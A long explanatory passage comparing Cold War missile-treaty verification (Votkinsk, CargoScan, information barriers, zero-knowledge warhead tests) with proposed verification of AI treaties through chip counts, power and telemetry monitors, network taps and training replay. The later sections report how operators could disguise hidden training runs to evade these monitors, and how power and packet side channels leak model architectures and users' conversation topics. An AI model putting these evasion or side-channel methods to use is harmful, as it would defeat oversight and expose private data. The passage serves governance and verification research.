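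This worked because the treaty would count a declared canister as a missile whatever it contained. The plant had more to gain from hiding a missile in something it declared empty, so START concentrated the intrusive checks on those containers and vehicles. The inspected side had to satisfy the monitors that each one held no missile, and could do so by opening it.

START also replaced the neutron comparison with a simpler use of the same technology. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a neutron detector and a small radioactive source for calibrating it. Inspectors used such equipment to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. To check how many warheads a missile carried, they looked at its front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. The inspected side could cover the warheads, as long as inspectors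 could still count them.

The treaty dealt more fully with the kind of objection that had stopped CargoScan. If the inspected side concluded that monitoring equipment could do something unrelated to its task, it had to explain why, and the monitors could reply. If they still disagreed, both sides recorded their views in a joint document and could take the matter to a treaty commission or to diplomats. Meanwhile, the monitors could not use the equipment. At Votkinsk, this rule would have favoured the Soviet side, though the Soviets would have had to put their reasons in writing.

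In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to monitor four or five Soviet plants under START, possibly with more machines like CargoScan, at a cost of $25 million to $75 million a year. But the Americans set up only one post besides Votkinsk, a short-lived one at Pavlohrad in Ukraine.

### The end of the Votkinsk post

The INF Treaty gave the Americans the right to use CargoScan, but inspections under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001. The ban on SS-20s continued, but the Americans could no longer X-ray missiles to check compliance. The Moscow Times notes that START kept their mission at Votkinsk open longer. The mission closed when START expired in December 2009.

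New START, which took effect in 2011, did not provide for permanent monitors at any factory. Russia had objected that permanent monitoring had become one-sided, because American monitors still lived outside a Russian missile plant while no Russian monitors lived outside an American one. The Obama administration told critics in the Senate that the Bush administration had already decided not to keep the monitoring post at Votkinsk.

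The new treaty required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, which gave American satellites a chance to look for it. It also extended unique serial numbers to all the missiles it covered, and inspectors could check them at bases. American officials argued that these measures, together with satellites, were enough to track Russian missiles. Critics replied that permanent monitors would have seen every missile leave the factory, while satellites could miss one and inspectors visited each base only occasionally.

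## Sensors that report only an answer: information barriers and zero-knowledge tests

CargoScan recorded only two strips of each missile, but inspectors could study those strips as closely as they liked. This was acceptable because the edges of one stage were enough to identify an SS-25 and revealed little else. But any radiation measurement good enough to identify a nuclear warhead also contains information about its materials or design, which nuclear-armed states keep secret.

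Treaties have mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles and launchers. Researchers preparing for a treaty on the warheads themselves have developed two approaches. An information barrier lets an instrument measure something secret but shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. In a zero-knowledge test, the two sides set up the measurement so that the instrument never records the secret.

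### From the detector to a light

In a typical information barrier, a detector picks up gamma rays or neutrons from an object in a closed container. A processor in a sealed box analyses the signals, applies a rule both sides have agreed on, and turns on a green or red light. The inspectors see the light but not the readings.

The box also has to prevent indirect leaks. A design illustrated by the British Pugwash Group (2012) has a metal enclosure to block stray signals from the electronics and a "security watchdog" that reacts if someone opens the enclosure. A tungsten iris in front of the detector opens and closes so that inspectors don't know how much of the object's radiation gets through. If they knew, they might be able to estimate the source's strength from how long the measurement took.

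The simplest rule checks an attribute, a property that both sides expect every genuine item to have. In a demonstration described in *Measurement instrumentation for inspecting excess plutonium with classified characteristics*, the instrument measured an object's plutonium mass and the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, then compared each with a threshold that was not secret. If the mass threshold is 500 grams and the object contains 3 kilograms, the inspectors learn only that it contains more than 500 grams.

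But the inspected party, which researchers call the host, could remove 2 kilograms and still pass. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the two sides set the thresholds, the host knows exactly what it can divert without detection.

A template check is stricter. It compares the object's radiation pattern with that of a trusted reference item, so it could detect the missing 2 kilograms or a different type of warhead. The neutron test at former SS-20 bases was a template check without a barrier, since inspectors compared each missile with benchmark readings they could see. It is difficult to find a reference item that inspectors have reason to trust. One option is to take it from a deployed weapon chosen at random, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes.

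### The barrier built by Britain and Norway

In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes two prototypes built from a joint design, one in each country. A germanium detector measured the energies of gamma rays, and a battery-powered electronic unit checked whether they matched the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the data.

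The two countries tried the barrier in June 2009 during an exercise in Norway. They swapped roles, so the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times during the dismantlement, and it correctly confirmed the material each time. The exercise tested how well the device worked in the field more than whether it could catch a fake.

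Tests with real plutonium followed in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotope ratios. By then, the barrier checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, because weapons-grade plutonium contains relatively little plutonium-240. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples.

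*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) says the team used these results to evaluate how often the barrier would give a wrong answer in a laboratory, but it does not give the error rates. The paper describes the barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in real inspections.

Reistad, Syed and colleagues later re-examined plutonium data from the project in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019). Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how the software fitted peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum, and they concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. The software calculates the isotope ratio from the sizes of these peaks, so a poor fit could turn on the wrong light for a sample near the threshold.

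Even a correct green light would show only that the container held plutonium of the right grade, not that it held a bomb. The 2010 paper calls this the "initialization problem". The inspectors in the exercise asked for documents about the bomb's history, but the two countries concluded that such documents would have limited value without measurements to support them.

### Why it is hard for both sides to trust the light

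The host must be sure that the box does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that its light shows the correct result. Glaser and colleagues call the first check certification and the second authentication. The Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) report on an American system set both goals for a single device.

These goals conflict. Inspectors might recover the secret data if they could take the box apart after a measurement, but the host could rig it to show green every time if they could never examine it. Hidden functions are especially hard to find in modern chips, which contain millions of tiny components.

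Letting chance decide which equipment each side examines can reduce the conflict. The British and Norwegian team built its electronic unit from interchangeable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away and check it. After the measurement, they might be able to examine every module except the one that had processed the data. The team also wrote the software in both high-level and low-level languages to find out which was easier to check.

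*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method to protect the host. The inspecting party supplies several copies of an instrument, and the host takes all but two apart. If the inspecting party has altered two of ten copies, the chance that the host leaves those two intact is 1 in 45. But one altered copy might be enough to leak a secret, and if only one of the ten is altered, the chance that the host leaves it intact is 1 in 5.

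Inspectors also need to know something about the container. In a second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, the host refused for security reasons to discuss how its containers were made, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge how the host might fool the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the inspectors left without a suitable inspection strategy.

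### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid making a secret measurement that would then need protecting. They illustrated the idea with an example in which Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob checks that the buckets match in nine of the pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't tell what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

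Their first design for verifying warheads used random starting values in the same way. The version they published in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), replaced the random values with the complement of the expected measurement. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) explains how an inspection could work.

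1. The two sides agree on the total that each detector should record, for example 5,000 counts. This is the number it would record if the neutron beam reached it with no object in the way.
2. The host measures an item in private and prepares one set of detectors for each item in the test. It exposes each detector in advance until it holds 5,000 counts minus the number expected through the item.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the items and the energy of the neutrons. She then decides at random which set of detectors to use with which item. One of the items is a reference that she already trusts.
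4. The two sides expose the items to the beam, and each side measures the beam with its own instrument.
5. They read the detectors. If an item matches the preload, every detector should show about 5,000 counts.
6. The inspector chooses some of the detectors to erase and expose again, to check that they work properly.

Suppose one detector is behind a thick part of a warhead and another is behind a thin part.

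| | Behind the thick part | Behind the thin part |
|---|---|---|
| Preload | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Expected counts through a genuine item | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Expected total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Neutron counts vary randomly, typically by about the square root of the expected number. The inspector would therefore see 5,000 counts, plus or minus about 71, in each detector. She could have generated similar numbers on a computer without a warhead, so she learns nothing from them about the warhead's design.

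The preloads have to vary randomly too. If the host could load exactly 3,500 and 1,000 counts, only the counts from neutrons passing through the warhead would vary, by about 39 behind the thick part and 63 behind the thin part. After many tests, the inspector could work out from this difference where the warhead was thick. Preloading the detectors with a neutron beam prevents this because the two random variations add up to the same amount everywhere.

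If the host presents a fake that lets 1,900 neutrons through the thick part instead of 1,500, the detector would show about 5,400, which exceeds the expected total by more than five times the normal variation. The host could try to hide this by preparing a set of detectors for the fake, with a preload of 3,100. But if the inspector happened to use that set on the reference item and the other set on the fake, the reference item would show about 4,600 and the fake 5,400.

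With one reference and one fake, the host has a 50 percent chance of getting the pairing it needs, and about a 3 percent chance of getting it five times in a row. Glaser (2015) describes this as 50 percent confidence after one round and 95 percent after five.

Cheating becomes harder with more items, even in a single round. Philippe and colleagues considered ten items, nine of them fakes with matching preloads, and a test that misses a wrong pairing 10 percent of the time. The host would have a 10 percent chance of getting the right pairing and a 9 percent chance of getting a wrong one that the test misses, for a 19 percent chance of escaping detection.

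### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with detectors that had no electronics. Each was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that hit a droplet could turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubbles accumulated over several exposures. Pressurising the gel for about ten minutes turned the bubbles back into droplets.

The team arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel to represent a warhead and put them under an aluminium cover. They sent 14-MeV neutrons through the cubes towards a row of seven detectors that they had preloaded for the reference arrangement. They repeated each test ten times and added the results, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

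The last column of the table shows how often a genuine item would give a result at least as far from the expected totals.

| Object tested | Difference from the reference | Probability for a genuine item |
|---|---|---|
| Valid item | None | 47% |
| Fake 1 | Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Fake 2 | One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Fake 3 | One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 quadrillion |
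| Fake 4 | One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

Three of the fakes were easy to detect. Fake 4 was harder because aluminium also blocks many neutrons, 27 percent per inch compared with 44 percent for steel. If the two sides had agreed to reject only results with a probability below 1 percent, Fake 4 would have passed. The researchers suggested a stricter test or more repetitions for such small differences.

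For the valid item, the detector counts typically differed from the expected total by about 51 bubbles, close to the predicted 54. This agrees with the claim that a successful test reveals nothing about the object. The difference was larger than the ideal variation of about 35 bubbles because the calibration and the host's measurement of the reference added errors. The host would have to reduce the error in its reference measurement, since that error could reveal information if inspectors tested many items.

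The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The team used the reference preload in every test, so they did not try the inspector's random choice.

### How a failed test can reveal the secret

The method's main weakness is that it protects the secret only when the test succeeds. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that a mismatch exposes part of the preload. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload and could work out the warhead's image from it.

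This risk may discourage the host from cheating, but an honest host could lose secrets by accident. If an item is slightly out of place, some detectors near its edges record too many neutrons and others too few, which shows where the edges are. Each error may be too small to notice, but the same error repeated over many inspections could reveal the design.

Inspectors would probably also want to see the equipment reject a fake, and that would reveal part of the preload too. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing the counts from all the detectors before showing them, so inspectors would not know which detector each one came from. They caution that the overall variation might still reveal something.

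Inspectors also need a genuine warhead as the reference item at every test, because without one a set of identical empty containers could pass. They must be sure that nobody has replaced the warhead since the last test. Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, which limits how often they can repeat it.

### Recent work on simpler instruments

Kowitt and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026. Their information barrier has about 500 simple electrical components, each large enough to check individually, and no software. It uses the fact that uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the circuit can select an energy by passing only signals from a particular time window to the counter. The full detector signal appears in only 15 components, which the host can examine especially carefully.

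To protect the remaining information, the host puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Inspectors measure the foil and the object together, so they can't tell how much uranium is in the object. Engel and Danagoulian had earlier demonstrated this method, with equipment that recorded much more data, in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019).

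The team tested the new circuit on a plate of highly enriched uranium, representing a genuine item, and a plate of depleted uranium, representing a fake. It counted neutrons in one window where uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and another where it does not. The ratio of the two counting rates was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium. The difference was about six times its statistical uncertainty, so it was very unlikely to be chance.

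The comparison was fairly easy because the two plates were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team has not yet tested whether the circuit can detect a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was unstable, and the main result used only the two days when it worked steadily. In a real inspection, the two sides would still have to agree on how to check the rest of the equipment, including the detector and its power supply.

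Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combined deep learning with a zero-knowledge protocol. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) examines the mathematics of reconstructing an object from measurements with a single detector instead of an array. This matters because measurements that are harmless individually might reveal a design when combined.

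*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way for states to exchange frequent updates on their stockpiles and prove that the figures comply with a treaty without disclosing the details. Inspectors would still need a way to check that the physical warheads matched the figures.

According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. All these methods therefore remain untested in conditions like those at Votkinsk, where the two sides distrusted each other and the plant had missiles to deliver.

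### A pass-or-fail CargoScan

An attribute check would have suited Votkinsk well. Both sides already knew the lengths of the two second stages, so a threshold halfway between them, at 2.97 metres, would not have revealed a secret. A sealed processor could have found the edges of the stage in the two strips, calculated its length and turned on a green light if the length was above the threshold. The 10-centimetre margin on either side equals about 11 pixels at the railcar's normal speed.

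Like the inspectors, the processor would have needed an accurate figure for that speed. It would also have needed a third light for an unreadable scan. Without one, a red light could have meant a banned missile or a faulty machine. After a red light, the Soviet side could have opened the canister, as it had to when a missile failed the neutron test. The two sides would have had to decide whether that opening counted towards the eight allowed each year.

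The Americans would have lost some protection against cheating. An inspector looking at an image might notice an extra layer around the stage, a possible sign of the disguise Lajoie described. A processor that measured only length would have passed any disguise with edges in the right places. The Americans would also have had no image to use as evidence in a later dispute.

A sealed processor without permanent storage would have met the Soviet objection to magnetic tape, provided the Soviets could confirm that it had no hidden memory. It would also have kept the remaining details of the SS-25 from the inspectors. But the missing drawings would have mattered even more, because Soviet engineers would have needed to understand the processor well enough to trust it. The two sides would also have needed more joint procedures for sealing, testing and replacing it.

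The barrier would not have affected the objections about X-ray safety and the missile's fuel, because the beam would have been the same. Scanning only the two strips would still have made sense, so that a leak from the processor could not reveal the rest of the missile.

A zero-knowledge test would have been much harder to arrange. It would have needed X-ray detectors that could hold a preload, since the bubble detectors in the 2016 experiment did not respond to X-rays. The two sides would also have needed a reference SS-25. They could have opened its canister to confirm that it had three stages, but would then have had to guard it jointly between tests. In March 1990, guarding one missile for nine days held up a delivery.

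The railcar's movement would have been another problem. If its speed had differed by 1 percent from the speed used for the preload, the image would have been about 3.4 centimetres, or nearly four pixels, out of place by the end of the scan. The agreement allowed much larger variations in speed. A genuine SS-25 could therefore have failed the test, and the mismatch would have revealed some of the details that the Soviets wanted to hide.

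## What an AI monitor would need to know, and what it could reveal besides

Inspectors at Votkinsk had to find out whether a canister held an SS-20, which they could do by measuring the length of one stage. A treaty on AI would need equally narrow questions for inspectors to answer. Governments have not agreed on any such questions, but in 2026 people at the leading AI companies asked for the tools to verify a treaty.

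On 28 July 2026, employees of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a company or country that slowed down alone would risk falling behind, so each would need to verify that the others were slowing too.

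Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in two essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, but he rejects a complete halt. An agreement of this kind would allow most AI work and limit some of it. The allowed and the limited work could run on the same chips in the same building, much as a hidden SS-20 would have left Votkinsk through the same gate as the SS-25s.

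### Three narrow questions

Inspectors could check a good deal by answering three questions.

- Does a site hold only the AI chips that its owner has declared?
- Did a training run use more computation than the agreement allows?
- Are chips that supposedly serve users secretly training a model?

Governments care about whether an AI model is dangerous, and a limit on computation is a substitute for measuring that directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts such a limit because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a better one. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia A100 chips, released in 2020, could do roughly that many in a year at their top speed for a common number format.

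Data centres contain many secrets unrelated to these questions. The most valuable are a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Companies also protect a model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), their training methods and their users' conversations. Governments may want to hide military work done on the same chips.

### Counting and sealing the chips

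START's monitors read serial numbers on missiles, and inspectors could do the same with chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-copy identity numbers. Seals on a data centre's server enclosures could show whether anyone had added or swapped a chip between visits.

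Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of reading every number. If 100 of the 10,000 chips in a building were undeclared, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The owner might instead put the extra chips in a hidden room. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest adopting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design, partly by visiting it during construction.

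Inspectors can sometimes use a chip count to answer the question about computation as well. Even in their fastest number format, 5,000 A100s could do just under 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors knew that a site had no more chips than that, they could rule out a larger run there within the year without measuring anything else. They would still have to consider whether the owner had split a run between several sites.

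Counting chips reveals how much computing power a state has at each site and how quickly it is adding more, which could be sensitive at a military facility. Inspectors and cameras would also reveal the building's layout. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours directed by an auditor as "relatively invasive". But counting doesn't require reading any stored data, so the model weights and users' conversations stay private.

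The bigger problem is chips at undeclared sites, which are much harder to watch than Votkinsk was with its two exits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them but had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

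### Detecting training from a building's power supply

Training an AI model makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall in a regular cycle. In each step, the chips calculate how to correct the model, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. In a large run, the cycle repeats about once a second. Electricity use has no such cycle when chips are answering users' questions, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

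Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In their simulations, a meter taking only two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most successful was to drastically vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to get the same training result.

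These results apply to a site whose main activity is secret training. In the simulation, the main workload used 90 percent of the peak power, and smaller training jobs ran in the background whether or not the operator was cheating. A hidden run that used a tenth of the site would be much harder to notice. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm, and the team has not yet tried the method on a real data centre.

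### Measuring the power of a single chip

A sensor on each chip could find smaller runs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier could tell training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The most informative signal was the optimiser update, the part of each training step that changes the model's weights.

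In the disguise that was hardest to detect, the operator trained only a small set of added weights and served the model as usual between updates. When the classifier had not seen this disguise before, it caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised that rate to at least 98 percent. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

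Their recordings did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. This training naturally contains long stretches that look like serving, so it could be harder to recognise than the training they tested.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of training. He recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or serving, and set the monitor to flag anything that looked different. This is a template check, like the neutron test at former SS-20 bases. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among periods of serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

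As with the missiles, the comparison is reliable only if the reference is. When Kimpson used recordings of an idle chip to set the alarm level but left them out of the description of normal work, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could also cheat during the reference recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level stopped the monitor from detecting one type of hidden run. Kimpson's test used one chip and a very small model, so it is unclear how well the method would work at a large site.

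### Why a power meter cannot count operations

Power draw is much less useful for checking how much computation a site has done. The energy needed for one operation depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and even the values the chip multiplies, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how many extra operations a cheating operator could hide.

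Suppose the declared work uses half of a machine's capacity, and an honest operation could plausibly take anything from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. The operator runs the work at 1 unit per operation, but the inspectors have to accept a reading of up to 1.5. This leaves 0.5 units unexplained for each declared operation, or 0.25 units for each operation the machine could do at full capacity. If hidden operations in a simpler number format take 0.5 units each, the operator can hide work equal to half the machine's capacity. Any slack in the energy used for cooling and other overheads lets the operator hide more.

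The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. An A100 processes 8-bit whole numbers twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers common in AI, so it could do as many 8-bit operations in half a day of free time as 16-bit operations in a full day. Energy is therefore the tighter limit in this example.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements of A100s that the hidden work could reach 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. This figure combines the conditions most favourable to a cheat, which might not all be possible at once. But a cheat whose schedule matched the energy use of honest work could still hide at least 41 percent of declared capacity.

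If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose several other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent. At a site able to do 10^26 operations a year, 5.9 × 10^24 could still be hidden. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran, which a meter cannot confirm.

### What else power readings reveal

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) showed in *Energon* that fairly slow power readings can expose a model's architecture. They imagined a cloud customer who shares a chip with a stranger and reads the chip's power use and temperature seven times a second. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, mostly on an Nvidia A40, and trained a program on 80 percent of them. On the rest, the program identified a language model's family with 95 percent accuracy and an image model's family with 91 percent.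 It also classified settings such as the number of layers without error.

The models were small by current standards, and the program had already been given recordings of them. The experiment therefore shows that an observer could recognise a familiar design, but reconstructing an unfamiliar one would be harder.

Other physical signals may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered model architectures and weights from physical emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports that electromagnetic signals from a small device's processor revealed words a language model was generating and part of the meaning of the user's prompt. Data-centre chips are a different target, but an inspected party would have good reason to refuse an antenna beside its servers.

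A meter for the whole building blurs these details because it measures thousands of chips together. It would still show when the site was busy, and a sudden rise in activity during an international crisis could hint at military use. In a large declared training run, the chips work in sync, so the meter would also show how long each training step takes. That time depends partly on the size of the model and how the developer has divided it among the chips, so it might help a rival estimate both.

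Inspectors may not need very fast sensors, even to monitor single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. A slower probe would probably reveal less about the calculations, though nobody seems to have measured how much less.

### Tapping the network

A network tap copies some or all of the data that passes along a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest recording a random sample of the traffic between chips or servers, then checking whether it matches the declared workload. This could show whether a site is training in secret and whether a declared run took place as described.

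Monitoring the traffic between chips would expose the most information. Depending on how a developer has divided a model, the chips may send each other weights, corrections to the weights, or partial results from users' conversations. If the operator encrypted the traffic, inspectors could make little use of it unless the operator shared the key. To monitor every connection, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware beside the chips.

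*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes moving the tap to the link between the data centre and the outside world. This would keep the traffic between chips private, but inspectors would have only raw evidence for later checks and would not see the computation. The link also carries users' questions and the model's answers.

Encryption would not fully protect those users. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or looked only at the size and timing of encrypted data packets from 28 popular language models. The models send their answers a little at a time, so the pattern of packets differs from one answer to the next. A classifier could often tell from these patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, scoring above 98 percent on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

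The researchers also considered a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the chosen topic. For many of the models, the classifier could find 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on a topic such as money laundering without any false alarms. In a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, it would find between 5 and 20. Random padding, grouping words together and inserting extra packets all made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

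A tap that recorded only packet sizes and times might still reveal what people were asking about, even if it sounded harmless to a negotiator. Hourly totals would reveal far less but would also be less useful for checking a declaration.

### Taking readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and other figures. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings, taken once a second, to distinguish training from other workloads. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time across about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. When they designed disguises for training runs with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on disguises it had not been trained on.

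The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the recordings that contained no training. If that rate held at a site with 10,000 chips, all serving users, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. Inspectors would have to wait for repeated alarms before treating them as evidence.

Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings, which they describe as privacy-preserving because they do not include weights, training data or settings. Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred a model's settings from two of the nine, power and temperature. They took seven readings a second, while Rahman and Tajdari took one, so the slower rate may offer some protection. The classifier's answer, training or not, reveals very little, but the stored readings could reveal much more.

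When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, the company replied that customers with sensitive work should turn these readings off, but an AI monitor might require those customers to leave them on.

Operators could also send false readings, since they control the software that reports them, so Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant hardware and digitally signed readings. Baker and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version in which each chip would sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. Verifiers could use these certificates to answer the questions about computation and hidden training more precisely than they could with any external sensor. But the certificates would depend on security features with a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features.

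### Replaying saved training steps

Developers regularly save a model's state during training. Inspectors could pick two consecutive saved states at random, rerun the training steps from the first and check that the result roughly matched the second. A match would be good evidence that this part of the declared run had taken place. Having the developer commit to the saved states earlier would make it hard to invent them afterwards.

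Replaying the declared work can confirm how much computation it needed, but it cannot find work that the operator did not declare. Power meters record the energy used by all the work, but they don't show what the work was for. Combining the two methods therefore greatly narrowed the uncertainty in the calculation by Kimpson and colleagues. A determined cheat might still be able to fake saved states that pass the replay, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems.

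To rerun even one step, a computer needs the weights, the code and the training data for that step. Replay therefore uses nearly everything a developer wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose running the replay on a separate group of computers that the inspecting party secures, while the inspected party controls what information leaves the room.

### How much access is enough

Researchers disagree about whether simple sensors can provide enough information for verification. Rahman and Tajdari argue that regulators mainly need to know whether a chip is being used for training, and that basic readings can show this. Baker and colleagues consider such classification useful but too coarse to fully meet any of their verification goals.

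Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the rules they have in mind. If an agreement forbids all training on certain chips, a yes-or-no answer is enough. Baker and colleagues also want to verify rules about the content of AI work, such as a requirement that a model pass certain safety tests before release. A power meter can't check that, because someone has to run the tests on the actual model.

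Amodei's proposed speed limit is hard to monitor for a similar reason. AI systems that write code and plan experiments for their own developer are answering requests, as they do for paying customers. A sensor that only detects whether a system is training or serving could not distinguish the developer's own use from customers' use.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their computation among uses such as research and serving customers, and that they let outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every proposal for pacing AI, short of switching the chips off, needs these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching.

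*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records an AI monitor would need. Companies would publish only broad percentages, such as the share of computation that went to research on new capabilities. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra safeguards. But the sample records behind the published percentages list the user, the model, the type of chip and the names of training programs and data. A domestic auditor might be able to see such records under a duty of secrecy, but a rival government would learn a great deal from them.

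Amodei also supports placing outside evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Such access could work between a company and an auditor it trusts, but between rival states it would be like letting American inspectors onto the factory floor at Votkinsk.

Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, think inspectors, cameras, sensors and replay could together control the chips at known sites, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. They expect finding hidden chips to become the harder task as dangerous models need less computation. But their analysis deliberately leaves out commercial and sovereignty concerns, so it does not consider whether a state would accept that much access.

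They also compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include external sensors and three include rerunning declared work. One of the eight, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues (2025), includes inspectors, cameras, and sensors on and off the chip, but not reruns.

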